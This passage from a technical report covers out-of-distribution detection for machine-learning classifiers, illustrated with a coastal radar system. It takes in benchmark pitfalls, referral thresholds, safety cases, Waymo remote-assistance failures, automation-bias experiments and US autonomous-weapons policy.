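Some test sets make detectors look worse than they are, because some of the "unfamiliar" images contain familiar objects. If 10% of the images in such a set contain them, a perfect detector set to accept 95% of familiar images will accept 9.5% of the set, and these correct decisions will be counted as errors. Rozumnyi and colleagues report that the NINCO study found such images in the existing ImageNet benchmarks it sampled. On a cleaned collection from 11 of those benchmarks, the best detector for the image model EVA02-L accepted 12% of the unfamiliar images.

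*Fi-ImageNet-1k* addresses the reverse problem, "familiar" images that belong to none of the known classes. An earlier project had rechecked all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these using a description by GPT-5.4, reverse image searches and pictures of similar classes, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found 655 images that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One showed a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Another 962 images belonged to a known class, and 980 remained unclear.

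With EVA02-L, the best of the 21 detectors failed to flag 65% of the 655 images, almost four times the rate for NINCO. The rate was at least 64% for all eight image classifiers. The set is small, but the sampling error is less than 4 points, too little to explain the difference. The AUROC for EVA02-L was still 84%, which many readers would consider good.

These images are hard because people had already mistaken them for a known class when ImageNet's makers collected them. They also come from the same source as the familiar images, so a detector can't rely on differences in photographic style. The set is therefore a reasonable stand-in for an intruder disguised as a fishing boat. But because it contains only convincing look-alikes, results on it are a poor estimate of how well detectors handle unfamiliar inputs in general.

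Rozumnyi and colleagues also gave vision-language models different lists of things outside the known classes. With a list drawn from a general dictionary, the models missed an average of 75% of the images of unknown objects. When a language model listed 20 close look-alikes for each known class, the average fell to 59%, and the best model missed 51%. With the correct names of the 655 objects, the average was 14%, and the best model missed 6%. So the models could distinguish most of these objects from the known classes when given the right names. For a coastal camera, a list of craft that resemble fishing boats would probably help more than a long list of unrelated objects.

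A different fault makes detectors look better than they are. Developers sometimes fit a detector to examples from an unfamiliar dataset, then test it on other examples from the same dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, show that the detector may have learned to recognise that dataset. They compared this procedure with fitting the detector without any examples from the test dataset. The figures are AUROCs, averaged over 11 ImageNet models and six CIFAR-100 architectures.

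| Detector | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fitted to unfamiliar data | 89% | 89% | 81% | 81% |
| Linear detector fitted to all features | 99% | 92% | 95% | 75% |

On CIFAR-100, fitting the detector appeared to improve it by 14 points but made it 6 points worse on a new dataset. Choosing a single setting using OpenOOD's tuning images did not inflate the results in this way. An operator who fits a detector to simulated intruders should therefore test it on intruders from a different simulator, because the detector may have learned to recognise the simulator rather than the intruders.

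### Detecting anomalies over time

Image benchmarks present each picture separately, but a surveillance system processes a scene as it develops. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft that a trained program lands on the moon. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights, then tested them on 20 flights for each of nine kinds of anomaly. Every anomaly began at step 166 of a flight of up to 500 steps. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each anomaly and how many steps its alarm took. A delay of 334 steps means that the alarm never sounded.

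| Anomaly | AUROC | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, missing or shuffled readings (three anomalies) | 99.8–99.9% | Less than 1 step |
| Sudden shift in all readings | 99.7% | 0 steps |
| Engine control stuck | 92% | 45 steps |
| Movements suddenly larger than normal | 93% | 297 steps |
| Movements gradually larger than normal | 87% | 326 steps |
| Readings arrive late | 70% | 323 steps |
| Movements larger only while the main engine is commanded | 64% | 334 steps |

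Anomalies were sometimes easy to detect even when each reading looked plausible on its own. When readings were shuffled in time, for example, a detector that uses recent averages and trends caught the change at once. The detectors had more trouble with late readings, which still follow a normal sequence but no longer match the program's actions, and with changes that occurred only during one action. Detecting a coordinated incursion by boats that each look normal would therefore depend largely on whether the detector measures the relation between them.

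A high AUROC did not guarantee a timely alarm. The detector with the highest average AUROC, 87%, predicts the next state from the current state and action, then scores the prediction error. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score it gave to normal flights held back for this purpose, so its alarm took an average of 272 steps. The detector that uses recent averages and trends had an AUROC of 84% and took 49 steps. The cumulative sum, which adds up scores over time, had an average AUROC of only 50%, no better than guessing. This result covers one choice of statistic and settings, but it shows that adding up scores does not automatically help.

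One detector in the benchmark appeared to separate anomalies from normal behaviour with an AUROC of 90%, but its score tended to rise late in every flight. When Mittag and colleagues compared each anomalous step with the same step of a normal flight, the AUROC fell to 54%. Testers of the coastal system should likewise compare an incursion at dusk with ordinary traffic at dusk. All these results come from one simulated spacecraft, and the researchers present them as a demonstration of the benchmark.

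### Detecting unknown objects within a scene

A camera system usually has to find each boat in a wide view before classifying it. Object-detection models do this by drawing a box around each object. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) compares methods for flagging boxes that contain an object of an unknown class. The figures below are FPR95 for Faster R-CNN, a common object-detection model. Its familiar classes came from general photographs (PASCAL-VOC) or road scenes (BDD100K), and the unknown objects came from another collection, MS-COCO.

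| Method | General photographs | Road scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 72% | 81% |
| Energy | 57% | 60% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97% | 57% |
| Nearest neighbours | 60% | 43% |
| PLUM (the researchers' own method) | 44% | 24% |

PLUM compares each box only with familiar boxes of similar size, and treats boxes cut off by the edge of the image separately. A single threshold for all boxes would spread false alarms very unevenly. On road scenes, with a false-alarm target of 5%, a single threshold flagged almost none of the familiar boxes in some groups and up to 37% in others. Ranking boxes within their own group narrowed the range to 3–6%. The same approach could suit the coastal system, with separate thresholds for small and large boats and for calm and rough seas, if the operator has enough ordinary recordings of each combination.

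The familiar and unknown objects in this benchmark come from different datasets, so a method can score well by recognising the style of the photographs. To check for this, the researchers applied PLUM to patches of background that contained no detected object. In one of the four pairings of datasets, PLUM still separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 74%, so part of its success in that pairing is unrelated to unknown objects.

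### Can any detector work in general?

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 proof that no method can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input. They call detection learnable if a single method, trained only on familiar data, approaches the best possible result as the amount of data grows, for every permitted combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

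In a simple example, half of ordinary boats travel at 10 knots and half at 20, and 60% of the boats the system encounters in use are novel. The novel boats either all travel at 10 knots or all travel at 20. In each case, the best rule flags every boat travelling at the novel boats' speed, and is wrong only about the ordinary boats at that speed, which are 20% of all boats. But a method that learns only from ordinary boats receives the same data in both cases, however many recordings it has, so it produces the same rule. If that rule flags boats at 10 knots and the novel boats travel at 20, it is wrong about 80% of all boats.

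This example relies on familiar and unfamiliar inputs that overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. For fully connected networks and inputs that don't overlap, however, they find that detection is learnable if and only if there are finitely many possible inputs. They also conclude that it is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ in both content and style. They advise designing different detectors for different situations instead of expecting one that always works.

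*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) calls such results highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. It distinguishes uniform learning, which roughly requires one amount of data to be enough in every permitted case, from non-uniform learning, which lets the amount vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive when only non-uniform learning is required. Even so, no amount of data is enough in the two-speed example, and an operator can't tell from these results whether 100,000 tracks are enough for a particular coast.

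Li and colleagues raise the more practical objection that common detectors can measure only whether a classifier's features are unusual or its choice of label is uncertain, not whether the input came from outside the training distribution. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 54%, because the training had never required the network to tell a dog from a cat. Familiar images can also be mistaken for unfamiliar ones. A photograph that shows several known objects often gets low confidence, and detectors could barely distinguish such photographs from those of new classes.

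Li and colleagues then tested how much information about novelty the features contain by training a linear classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with features from the largest model, which had learned from internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a hard test set. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a more complex classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. Ordinary detectors, which had no unfamiliar examples to learn from, did even worse.

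Later results support much of Li and colleagues' diagnosis but also suggest a partial answer to their objection. In the object-detection study, PLUM's distance measure had an AUROC of 93% on features from just before the layers specific to the known classes, but only 65% a few layers later. The later layers had lost information about unknown objects, as Li and colleagues would expect, but a detector could still use the earlier layers. The vision-language models that improved so much when given the right names also contained the necessary information. Li and colleagues recommend training on many classes. Their objection therefore applies most strongly to a narrow model such as the coastal classifier, which learned only the features needed to separate four classes.

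### Strange inputs and wrong answers

Operators care about unfamiliar inputs mainly because the model may be wrong about them, but the strangest inputs are not always the ones it gets wrong. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested this with models that predict patients' survival from medical scans. Across 16 combinations of task and changed scanning conditions, it compared how easily detectors recognised each change with how much the change harmed the predictions. For the method that the paper highlights, the Spearman's rank correlation between the two was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Some changes were easy to detect but did little harm, while others did serious harm and were only moderately detectable.

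Testers should therefore also count how many of the model's confident errors a detector flags. Suppose model A made 45 confident errors on the 200 storm cases, and the detector flags 60 of those cases, including nine of the errors. It catches 20% of the errors, whereas flagging 60 cases at random would catch about 30%. The detector may have correctly identified the strangest cases, but it would not have made the system safer.

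### A million tracks a day

Even a detector with good benchmark results can overwhelm its operator with false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose the coastal system processes 1,000,000 tracks a day, of which 10 are novel. A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary tracks produces about 50,000 false alarms. With an FPR95 of 40%, the detector catches 6 of the 10 novel tracks, so only about one alarm in 8,300 is correct. At ten seconds per alarm, checking them all would take 139 hours of work each day.

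The operator could raise the threshold until only 50 ordinary tracks a day (0.005%) trigger the detector. The share of novel tracks it would still catch depends on the most extreme scores, which cannot be determined from AUROC and FPR95. If the scores of ordinary and novel tracks are normally distributed with the same spread, an FPR95 of 40% corresponds to an AUROC of 91%. At the stricter threshold, this detector would catch about 2% of novel tracks, or roughly one every four days. A storm would worsen this trade-off by raising the scores of ordinary tracks too.

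## What should happen when an input is flagged?

A flag is useful only if the system responds with something safer than acting on the model's answer. The operator has to choose that response in advance, because a boat off the coast keeps moving while people decide how to respond.

### When to refer a case to a person

Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 units of harm and referring a case to a person costs 1. If *p* is the chance that the model is wrong, acting on its answer costs 100*p* on average. Referral is cheaper when 100*p* is more than 1, so the system should refer whenever the chance of error exceeds 1%. In general:

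refer if *p* > cost of a referral / cost of a wrong answer

By this rule, the coastal system's 90% threshold is right only if a mistake is ten times as bad as a referral. A single threshold is also too crude when some mistakes are worse than others. If dismissing an intruder is 1,000 times as bad as a referral, the system should refer any track with more than a 0.1% chance of being an intruder, even if "harmless" is by far the most likely answer.

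Nobody can observe *p* for a single track, so the software normally uses 100% minus the model's confidence. Suppose the model reports 99.9% confidence on each of 1,000 storm tracks but is right on only 80% of them. The software calculates that acting on a track has an average cost of 0.1 units, less than the 1 unit for referring it, so it refers none of them. The 200 mistakes then cost 20,000 units, whereas referring every track would have cost 1,000. If the model were well calibrated, it would make about one mistake in the 1,000 tracks, at a cost of 100 units, and acting would be the right choice. Over-confidence therefore stops the software from referring the inputs where referral would help most.

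An OOD detector can partly fix this if the operator replaces the model's confidence with an error rate measured in tests. If the model was wrong on 15% of flagged storm tracks, the expected loss from acting on such a track is 15 units, and the system should refer it whatever the model's confidence. The system will still act on confident mistakes that the detector does not flag.

If the duty officer also makes mistakes, with probability *h* and the same loss of 100, a referral has an expected loss of 1 + 100*h*, so the system should refer only when *p*, the model's chance of error, is greater than 1% + *h*. For example, if the officer misjudges 20% of radar echoes in a storm, the system should refer an echo only when *p* is above 21%.

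### Where a detector fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Hodge and colleagues reviewed how OOD detection can support this argument and found a role for it throughout a system's life.

| Stage | What OOD detection contributes |
|---|---|
| Specification | A measurable target, such as the share of unfamiliar inputs to catch at a given false-alarm rate, and a planned response to each flag |
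| Data collection | Evidence of gaps and wrong labels in the training data |
| Training and testing | Evidence of where the model falls below its safety requirements, and a criterion for release |
| Operation | Alerts about single inputs, and warnings of slower changes that may require retraining and a revised safety case |

The response needs to be planned this early because it affects the design of the whole system. Software that refers tracks to an officer needs a reliable alert, a screen that shows the evidence and a way to act on the officer's reply in time. Hodge and colleagues note that very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer report the longest it could take.

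A flag means that the safety case may no longer apply, but the system may still be working safely. In one example, a robot learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under black ceilings, because the colour has nothing to do with the task, but a neural network may become highly uncertain there. An ideal detector would ignore such changes.

The right response also depends on the cause of the flag. Hodge and colleagues point out that a self-driving car may need to handle a blurred road sign differently from a sign it has never encountered. Similarly, the coastal system might use another sensor to check a familiar boat in fog, but it should refer an unknown type of craft to the officer.

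They also warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, since a system that fails 1% of the time can still cause serious harm. They consider how many unfamiliar inputs a detector misses more important than its AUROC, but add that too many false flags slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

### Comparing the possible responses

The coastal operator has four main options for a flagged track.

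| Response | In the coastal system | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe default | Keep the track on the display as a possible intruder | So many tracks remain that the officer overlooks the real intruder |
| Simpler backup system | Apply a fixed rule, such as an alarm for any craft approaching the shore above a set speed | The backup depends on the same faulty sensor data, or intruders know the rule and stay below the limit |
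| More sensing | Wait for another radar sweep or aim a thermal camera at the track | The boat arrives first, or the storm distorts the new data in the same way |
| Referral | Ask the duty officer to judge the track | The officer is overloaded, out of contact or wrong |

Some backup systems have safety guarantees. Hodge and colleagues describe a design by Musau and colleagues in which a program continually calculates the states a vehicle could soon reach. If any of those states is unsafe, a separate safety controller takes over from the trained model. This is possible because engineers can calculate how a vehicle moves. They have no comparable equation for telling whether a radar echo is an intruder, so a backup for the coastal classifier would need its own tests.

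Waiting can be the most dangerous response in an incursion. If a referred track sits unanswered in a queue, nobody intercepts the boat, just as if the track had been given an all-clear. At 20 knots, a boat covers about 600 m a minute, so a ten-minute delay brings it about 6 km closer.

The operator therefore needs to set a time limit for each referral and decide what to do when time runs out. Launching a patrol boat every time would send crews into dangerous seas for many false alarms. The first step could instead be to keep the track on the display, alert a second officer and aim another sensor at it. The operator could launch a patrol if the track was still unexplained when it came within a set distance of the shore.

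### When many inputs are flagged at once

Referral can also fail when too many cases arrive at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a confirmation request before driving on. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests spiked, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service in the area.

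The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a March 2026 public hearing gives a more serious account. Over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and that emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

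The blackout also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo blames the delays on the number of requests for help, but an event that makes cars need help can evidently also damage the network that carries their requests. A storm could likewise damage a coastal radar station's link with its duty officer.

These requests did not come from an OOD detector, and the cars already had a rule for dark signals, but the same thing could happen to any system that refers doubtful cases to a small group of people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, as of February 2026. If 1,500 cars asked for help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait nearly 11 minutes, even with all 70 workers answering.

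The coastal officer would be overwhelmed too. Suppose the detector refers 40 tracks an hour in moderate weather and each takes 30 seconds to judge, which keeps the officer busy for 20 minutes of every hour. In the earlier storm example, the share of ordinary tracks flagged rose from 5% to 64%, which would mean about 512 referrals an hour, but the officer can judge only 120. After one hour, 392 tracks would be waiting. A new track would then wait more than three hours to be judged, while a boat first detected 10 km offshore would land in about 16 minutes.

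Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power outages, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had introduced a kind of triage for operational problems. Asking for confirmation less often is reasonable if the cars handle dark signals well, but it removes a check. The coastal equivalent would be to raise the detector's threshold in storms. In the earlier example, doing so cut the share of novel tracks it caught from 97% to 44%.

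Triage avoids that loss because it changes the order of the queue instead of its length. The software could put the tracks that will reach the shore soonest at the top. It could also group flags that probably have the same cause, so the officer can deal with 300 patches of rain clutter in one decision. Grouping is risky during an incursion, because if twelve boats were wrongly grouped under "storm", the officer would dismiss them along with the clutter. Intruders could also send decoys to fill the queue.

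### Do people make good use of a model's advice?

A person's answer can make the outcome worse. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", although the bus was flashing red lights and had extended its stop arms, and the car drove past it. The weather was clear and there was no crash, according to preliminary findings by the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

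Waymo describes such replies as advice that the car can reject. Senator Markey's office questioned seven companies about remote assistance and reports that all of them claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office thinks the Austin incident casts doubt on this claim. In Austin, the car had been right to stop, so the referral replaced a safe action with an unsafe one.

People can follow a model's advice when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias, or reject it when it is right, which they call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point for both in May 2025. It compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

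Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers said came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. The results below are for AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

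| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures allow for differences in age, sex, accuracy in practice rounds, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues think military education may be the reason, but the comparison cannot prove it, because the cadets were volunteers from one academy and took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were more common.

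The bottom row of the table probably overstates algorithm aversion. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice, close to the 516 in the analysis. The total therefore seems to include trials in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. A cadet who answered correctly at first and kept that answer would then count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

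Rejecting good advice can still be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

The experiment also did not test whether people fail to act when a system raises no alarm. A confident all-clear in the coastal system would encourage this mistake, because the officer receives no advice to question. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A model that is almost always right in good weather could therefore leave its operator badly prepared to catch its errors in a storm.

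### Does showing uncertainty help?

The West Point experiment also tested whether people respond to information about an adviser's reliability. Participants learned either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training for the task or that its testing and training were still under way. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, while the comparable public sample showed no significant difference.

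This shows that cadets considered the adviser's stated reliability, but not that the information improved their decisions. The advice was equally likely to be right whichever description participants received, so trusting the "well tested" adviser more could not make them more accurate. The description also applied to the adviser in general, whereas a coastal officer needs to know how much to trust the model on one track.

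Paying attention to stated reliability could even do harm if the model is over-confident. An officer who has learned to take such figures seriously may be more willing to accept "99.9% clutter" when it is wrong. A more useful display would also show that the track is unlike the training data and that the model was wrong on 15% of similar tracks in tests.

Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, write that the most effective designs encourage people to check a system's output independently. They add that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The coastal display could show the officer the raw echo and ask for a judgement before revealing the model's label. This would take longer per track, so it would suit the few most urgent cases better than a queue of hundreds.

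### What defence policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines categories of weapon mainly by the human operator's role (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A classifier that only sorts radar tracks would probably fall outside the directive, but one that selected targets for a weapon might not. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

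The Department of Defense's summary of the directive includes three requirements that matter for unfamiliar conditions:

- The weapon's design must leave the people in charge of it room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force.
- The people who authorise or operate it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.
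- The weapon must have demonstrated appropriate performance and reliability under realistic conditions.

A weapon meant for use in storms would not meet the performance requirement with good results in calm seas alone. If its safety rules exclude severe storms, the operator has to follow them however confident the model is. None of the three requirements sets an error rate or a confidence threshold. The directive's 2012 edition, since replaced and quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, already listed "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, along with jamming and decoys.

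Allies use similarly broad wording. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the UK requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

People can exercise judgement without approving each target. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that they do so when they authorise force before deploying a weapon, and that the phrase "human in the loop" falsely implies continuous oversight. It also predicts that some weapons will operate without reliable communications. Such a weapon could not refer an unfamiliar input to anyone, so its designers would have to build in another response, such as breaking off the attack.

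The 2023 requirements may already have changed. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending.

US targeting doctrine has also moved towards greater autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished revision from April 2026. Under the revision, future systems would let AI start an action while a person monitors it, whereas at present a person starts the action. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The difference between approving and monitoring matters most when nobody responds to a flag. If the system needs a person's approval,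 the action waits, but if the person only monitors, the action could go ahead unless the designers make the system stop at a flag.
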